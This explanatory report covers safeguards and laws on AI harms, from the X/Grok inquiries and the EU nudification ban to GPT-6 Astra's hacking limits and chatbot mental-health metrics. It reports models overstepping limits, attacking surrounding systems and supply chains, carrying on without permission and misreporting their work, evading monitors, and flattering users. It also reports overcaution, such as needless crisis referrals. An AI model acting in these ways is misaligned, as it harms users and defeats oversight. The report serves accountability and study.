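In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal inquiry into whether X had carried out such an assessment and done enough to reduce the risks. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that limiting some functions to subscribers changed nothing, because child abuse material is no more acceptable when users pay. The Commission can order temporary measures while it investigates, but more than ten months later, on 3 December, Vergnolle was still waiting for a decision.

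The Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025 in a separate case over advertising transparency, the platform's design and researchers' access to data. In July 2026 it accepted X's proposals for correcting those breaches, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026). Access to data affects how well outsiders can measure abuse, and Marsh, of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, says X blocked the group's research into sexualised images.

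### Ofcom's inquiry

Ofcom opened its own investigation in January 2026 under Britain's Online Safety Act. In October, it said it had gathered extensive evidence on how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it and what moderators did with the reports. Ofcom had not yet decided whether X had broken the law. If it finds reasonable grounds to think so, it must send X a provisional view and consider the company's response before making a final decision.

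Ofcom's investigation covers images on X but not the creation of images in the separate Grok service, because the Act has gaps in how it treats chatbots.

The inquiry led to some changes even without a ruling. X tightened its age checks for pornography after Ofcom found that unverified accounts could sometimes see it. xAI, by then renamed SpaceXAI, stopped users with British internet addresses from making, viewing or sharing pornographic images through the separate Grok service. It also stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with British users. These changes do more to keep children from seeing pornography than to protect people from being depicted in it.

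### The European ban on undressing tools

An EU-wide ban on AI systems that make nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Lawmakers added it to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, after the outrage over Grok. The ban applies to companies that offer such systems and to people who use them to make such material. A company may still offer an image generator if it has adequate technical safeguards against such images, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

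For adults, the ban covers realistic images that show an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or show the person engaged in "sexually explicit activities", without explicit consent (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). An ordinary bikini covers the intimate parts, so the ban may not apply to many of the pictures that provoked it, such as a fake image of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. Transparent clothing is a harder case. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and will take comments until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

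On the first day of the EU's ban on sexualized deepfakes, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were keeping undressing apps off their services. Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day, according to research by a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. National authorities share enforcement with the EU's AI Office, but Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed theirs 15 months after the deadline.

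## Whether limits, safeguards and laws have reduced the harm

To find out whether a measure has reduced harm, researchers have to compare harm before and after it, or between people it covers and people it doesn't. Companies and governments have published very few of these comparisons. Most of the evidence is about an earlier step, such as how often a chatbot refuses a dangerous request or refers a suicidal user to a helpline.

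### GPT-2's nine months of staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI feared that people would use its language model GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abusive posts, so it released the model's four versions in order of size. It published the smallest that month and the largest nine months later. Anyone could download each version as soon as it came out. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company used those nine months.

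OpenAI published samples of text from all four versions of GPT-2 so that other people could build detectors, and arranged for four outside groups to study the model. One group, at Cornell University, examined how easily machine-written disinformation fools people. OpenAI staff also watched public forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. They found people discussing misuse, which they attributed to press coverage of the first announcement, but no large-scale misuse and no sharing of clearly malicious code.

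This doesn't show that delaying GPT-2's full release prevented any harm. Solaiman and colleagues noted that it was still hard to get consistently convincing text from a language model without a lot of human supervision, so GPT-2 may have been of little use to criminals. They also acknowledged that their monitoring could miss skilled groups, such as those working for governments. Students at Brown University published a similar model before OpenAI had finished releasing GPT-2, so the delay would have protected the public only briefly if the large model had been very dangerous.

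The nine months were more useful for research than for protection. During that time, OpenAI could decide whether to take the next step, but it could not recall the versions people had already downloaded. X, by contrast, could tighten the limits on Grok's image editor after release because it ran the software itself.

In 2022, Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, tried to keep that kind of control for a while by running the model on its own computers before publishing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days later, and that thorough research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks or months and sometimes years.

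A company's choice of early testers also affects what it learns. Outside testers may keep quiet about bad results if they fear losing early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed that a neutral board, not the developer, should choose the testers.

### Limits on Astra's hacking abilities

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for hacking. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The public version reviews code and repairs flaws but refuses to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that demonstrates a flaw by attacking it, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to the full abilities and planned to admit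 more defenders through a programme called Daybreak. In April, Anthropic had similarly limited its Mythos Preview model to selected technology and security companies (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the best available figure on misuse. When testers used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try more than once, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI also runs separate filters and monitors accounts for repeated attempts, so the real chance should be lower, but the company has not published a figure for all the safeguards together.

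No one has shown how many attacks the limits prevented, either. An attacker whom Astra refuses can use another model, or split the job into innocent-looking pieces as the testers of Anthropic's public model did. Releasing Astra in stages does little to answer this question, because vetted security companies don't behave like criminals. Their experience can show whether Astra is useful to defenders and whether it goes beyond its instructions.

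Tests of whether newer models overstep their limits less often have given conflicting results. OpenAI recreated some of the conditions that led to the Hugging Face attack and found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it gets from others. The institute ran these tests in simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A model that behaves well in one scenario may therefore not do so in another. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers tell it to, which weakens one of the safeguards meant to catch such behaviour.

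Safeguards can hinder legitimate users. OpenAI warned that its checks could slow or stop harmless work, including defensive security and long tasks unrelated to hacking. Users complained about the staggered release, and Altman apologised (TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). OpenAI doesn't necessarily lose money by restricting access, though, as Fortune (2026) reports that the company regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue.

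OpenAI's next decision is better evidence that a safety test can stop a launch. The company dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after internal tests found that the model sometimes carried on without permission and misreported what it had done. In April 2025, by contrast, it had released a flattering chatbot despite its testers' misgivings. But the faults in GPT-6.1 concerned work that a model does on its own, so the decision not to release it doesn't show whether a poor score on conversations about self-harm would also stop a release.

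### Three measures of the same improvement

OpenAI's October 2025 update for users in distress is the most thoroughly measured safeguard in a consumer chatbot. The company compared the new version of GPT-5 with earlier models. Automated graders checked replies in real use and in difficult test conversations, and psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to other difficult conversations.

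| Subject | Fall in poor replies, real use (compared with August's GPT-5) | Fall in poor replies, clinicians' ratings (compared with GPT-4o) | Fall in failures, automated test (compared with August's GPT-5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 39% | about 90% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | about 60% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | about 95% |

The clinicians found the smallest improvement on every subject. This is odd because they compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI considered worse than GPT-5. One explanation is that OpenAI had built some of the automated tests around the August model's failures, which left more room for improvement. Another is that OpenAI used the same written definitions of a good reply to train the model and to grade it, so the model may have learned to write replies that the grader rated more highly than a psychiatrist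 would.

The clinicians' figures are therefore the safer estimate, though they aren't independent either. OpenAI drew the reviewers from its own network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, and did not say whether the reviewers knew which model had written each reply.

Outside researchers also found GPT-5 better than its predecessor, GPT-4o. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, and psychiatrists at a Stanford laboratory compared the two in October 2025. Nina Vasan, the laboratory's director, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the user's symptoms instead of just recommending a crisis line. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI on the month-long trial also found GPT-5 significantly better, except when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

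*Between Help and Harm* (2025) reports a similar result for the smallest versions of the models. GPT-5-nano was less likely than GPT-4o-mini to give a harmful reply in a crisis, but 1.7% of its replies about self-harm and 5.3% of those about risky behaviour were still inappropriate or harmful.

The improvement may not have lasted. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), GPT-5 gave harmful replies in 12% of tests about suicide and self-harm, GPT-5.1 in 44% and GPT-5.2 in 29%. For eating disorders, the rates were 18%, 58% and 54%. Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health, did far better than all three. The percentages depend on the study's prompts and its definition of harm, so they don't apply to ordinary use, but the models can be compared because they were all given the same test. Companies need to repeat their safety tests for every version, because an update can undo earlier improvements.

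None of this shows how many people suffered less harm. To measure that, OpenAI would have needed to A/B test the update and count later crises in each group.

### Warning signs in long conversations

OpenAI also reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. Less than three weeks later, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) concluded that the performance of GPT-5 and three rivals "degraded dramatically" in long exchanges. Researchers from Common Sense Media and psychiatrists from Stanford had posed as teenagers to test the chatbots' responses to 13 mental health conditions. The chatbots usually responded well to a single, explicit statement such as "I want to end it", but they often missed symptoms that came out gradually.

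The two findings may both be right, because they come from different kinds of conversation. The results OpenAI published for long conversations came from users who asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm, where the model mainly has to keep refusing. Common Sense Media's testers only hinted at the problem, so the chatbot had to infer it. In one conversation about an imagined relationship with a celebrity, ChatGPT treated signs of psychosis as ordinary relationship trouble. Claude was better than the others at connecting scattered symptoms, though the testers still considered it unsafe for this purpose. They gave examples instead of failure rates, so it is unknown how often the chatbots miss such signs.

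A larger experiment with simulated users found a similar pattern. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) tested four models on 2,160 invented crises that grew worse in stages. Evaluators judged that GPT-5's replies improved the situation in 76.4% of cases at the first stage and 93.0% at the fourth. GPT-5 did worst when the danger was still mild and a good reply might have kept it from growing.

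### Complaints about a colder chatbot

Some users felt they had lost a friend in the move to a safer model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this complaint by scoring GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-5-mini on a ten-point scale. In mental health conversations, the empathy score hardly changed, from 8.80 for GPT-4o to 8.91 for GPT-5-mini. The score for detecting crises rose from 8.03 to 8.95, while the score for the safety of the advice fell from 9.79 to 9.28. The safety score fell much further in a scenario about panic attacks, from 9.68 to 7.64.

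The users could still be right despite these scores, because a chatbot can write a sympathetic reply and still disappoint someone who was used to constant praise, and because most of them had been using the full GPT-5, not the small version. The fall in the safety of advice shows that an average can hide a trade-off. OpenAI's October update also involved a trade-off. According to OpenAI, its rate of false answers on a test of short factual questions rose from 49% to 52%.

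In mid-October 2025, Altman wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. He was more confident than the evidence justified, since testers were still finding serious weaknesses in long conversations a month later. Wanting a warm chatbot is still reasonable, and a chatbot can be warm without agreeing with a delusion.

### A before-and-after test of ChatGPT for Teens

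OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It is a set of instructions, filters and settings that ChatGPT applies to accounts that appear to belong to people aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media had already tested ordinary teen accounts in July and early August, so it ran the same prompts again after the launch. The results appear in Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a referral to some kind of help. Testers then recorded what the replies to those 201 prompts contained.

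| Content of the reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Names a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Refers to a particular kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Offers any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encourages the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Uses urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The replies got worse in some ways and better in others. ChatGPT named a hotline in about 20 fewer of the 201 replies, but it referred more users to a trusted adult, and the share of replies that offered some resource hardly changed. Hotline referrals rose from 4% to 58% for substance use but fell from 63% to 3% for depression. Common Sense Media's clinical reviewers considered much of the advice sound, and in some areas better than before. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in 27 of 30 conversations about attention deficit disorder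 that didn't call for one, which could teach teenagers to ignore such referrals when they need them.

The teen mode may not have caused the changes. Common Sense Media acknowledged that the model may have changed between the two rounds of tests, and OpenAI began releasing Astra during the second. The testers also didn't measure how consistently they scored replies. Common Sense Media is critical of OpenAI and rated the product an "unacceptable risk", but the OpenAI Foundation helps fund the institute that ran the tests, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

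#### Alerts to parents

Parents who link their account to their child's can receive an alert when ChatGPT detects a serious risk. Testers created more than a dozen new linked accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on them for up to an hour, but received no alerts. On older accounts, they received two alerts before the launch and two after it. Of the first two, one came three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other came three days after. The later two came within an hour.

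Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend on weeks of accumulated history. OpenAI disputed the test, telling Marketplace that most of it may have ended before the controls were active, since linked accounts need about three hours before alerts can work (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026). That could plausibly explain the result, because the accounts with the longest history had presumably been linked the longest. But some of the new accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alert. The testers didn't report how many, so the result is a good reason to doubt the alerts but doesn't show how often they fail.

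Even reliable alerts would reach only some families, because parents who don't know their teenager uses a chatbot are unlikely to link an account. In *Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025), Common Sense Media told the US Senate that about seven in ten teenagers used chatbots but only 37% of their parents knew.

Alerts also reduce teenagers' privacy somewhat, because OpenAI's staff read flagged messages before notifying anyone. In some homes an alert could be dangerous. One of the invented teenagers wrote that her abusive father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. Sending more alerts would therefore not always make teenagers safer, just as more reports to the police would not always make the public safer.

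#### Guessing a user's age

The teen protections don't apply to a 13-year-old who signs up as an adult unless OpenAI works out the user's age, which it tries to do from conversation topics, times of use and other signals. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty and middle-school homework from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that the user was 13, but it never switched an account to the teen mode.

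Stricter age prediction would catch more children but also wrongly flag more adults. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people with adult accounts are under 18, and the system puts 80 of them into the teen mode along with 5% of the adults. It would miss 20 teenagers and misclassify 45 adults, who would have to prove their age to an outside verification company to get out.

In *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, Vaishnavi J (2025) asks how accurate such a system should have to be and notes that OpenAI had promised to apply the teen protections when it was unsure. The accounts in the test should have been easy cases under that rule.

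### What the new laws cover

California's Senate Bill 243 requires safeguards against everyday harm from companion chatbots, meaning chatbots that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user. Since January 2026, companies may offer these chatbots only if they have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Injured people can sue under the law.

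The law depends heavily on what a company knows. A court might have to decide whether OpenAI "knows" a user is 13 if its chatbot's replies have stated that age but the account is still registered to a 19-year-old.

From July 2027, companies must tell the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because more users are suicidal, detection has improved, or the chatbot is making needless referrals. To judge a safeguard, officials would also need to know how many of the users who should have received a referral got one.

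The European Union's AI Act covers some everyday harm as well as catastrophes. Before and after release, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026. However, the code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. The Commission's power to impose fines is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on users.

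New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans before release and report serious safety incidents afterwards. It mainly concerns disasters with many deaths or a billion dollars of damage, and a chatbot's part in one suicide would not meet that description. In Illinois, independent audits start in 2028. If the auditors only check whether a company follows its own frontier safety framework, they may never look at flattery or medical advice, since most frameworks leave those out.

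The White House accord of September 2026 asks companies to adopt internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty. It could still have some effect if the auditors publish what they find, including problems with products already on sale.

Older laws may change products sooner. Texas is seeking a court order as well as penalties in its consumer protection suit against OpenAI, according to FOX 7 Austin.

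### The comparison with side effects of medicines

Regulators of medicines have long collected reports of harm after a product goes on sale. In the United States, a drug company that learns of a serious and unexpected reaction generally has 15 days to report it to the Food and Drug Administration. Doctors and patients can send reports too. Analysts then look for reactions that people report unusually often with one drug. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

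(reports of the reaction with this drug ÷ all reports about this drug) ÷ (reports of the reaction with other drugs ÷ all reports about other drugs)

If 40 of 1,000 reports about one drug mention psychosis (4%), compared with 100 of 10,000 reports about other drugs (1%), the ratio is 4. Regulators can use this ratio to decide what to investigate, but it does not prove that the drug causes psychosis.

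A similar system for chatbots could reveal that one product accounts for an unusual share of reports about delusions. In March 2025, strange emails about ChatGPT went to OpenAI's leaders, who alone decided how to respond. With mandatory reporting, an outside body might have seen the most serious emails and compared them with complaints about other chatbots.

The comparison with medicines fails in several ways. A medicine has the same ingredients every time, while a chatbot's behaviour depends on the user's messages, its memory and its latest update. By the time enough reports have arrived to reveal a problem, the company may have replaced the version they describe. Patients usually know which medicine they took and may have a doctor who can recognise a side effect, but someone with a delusion may not realise that anything is wrong. News coverage can also increase the number of reports without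 any increase in harm.

One advantage of chatbots is that the company often has a complete record of the conversation, so investigators can see exactly what the user received. However, reading that record intrudes on people's most private thoughts.

The largest difference between medicines and chatbots is in testing before release. A new medicine normally has to pass controlled trials in people before it goes on sale, and later reports help identify side effects that those trials were too small or too short to detect. Most chatbots are released without any such trial, so regulators would have to interpret reports of harm without a comparison group.
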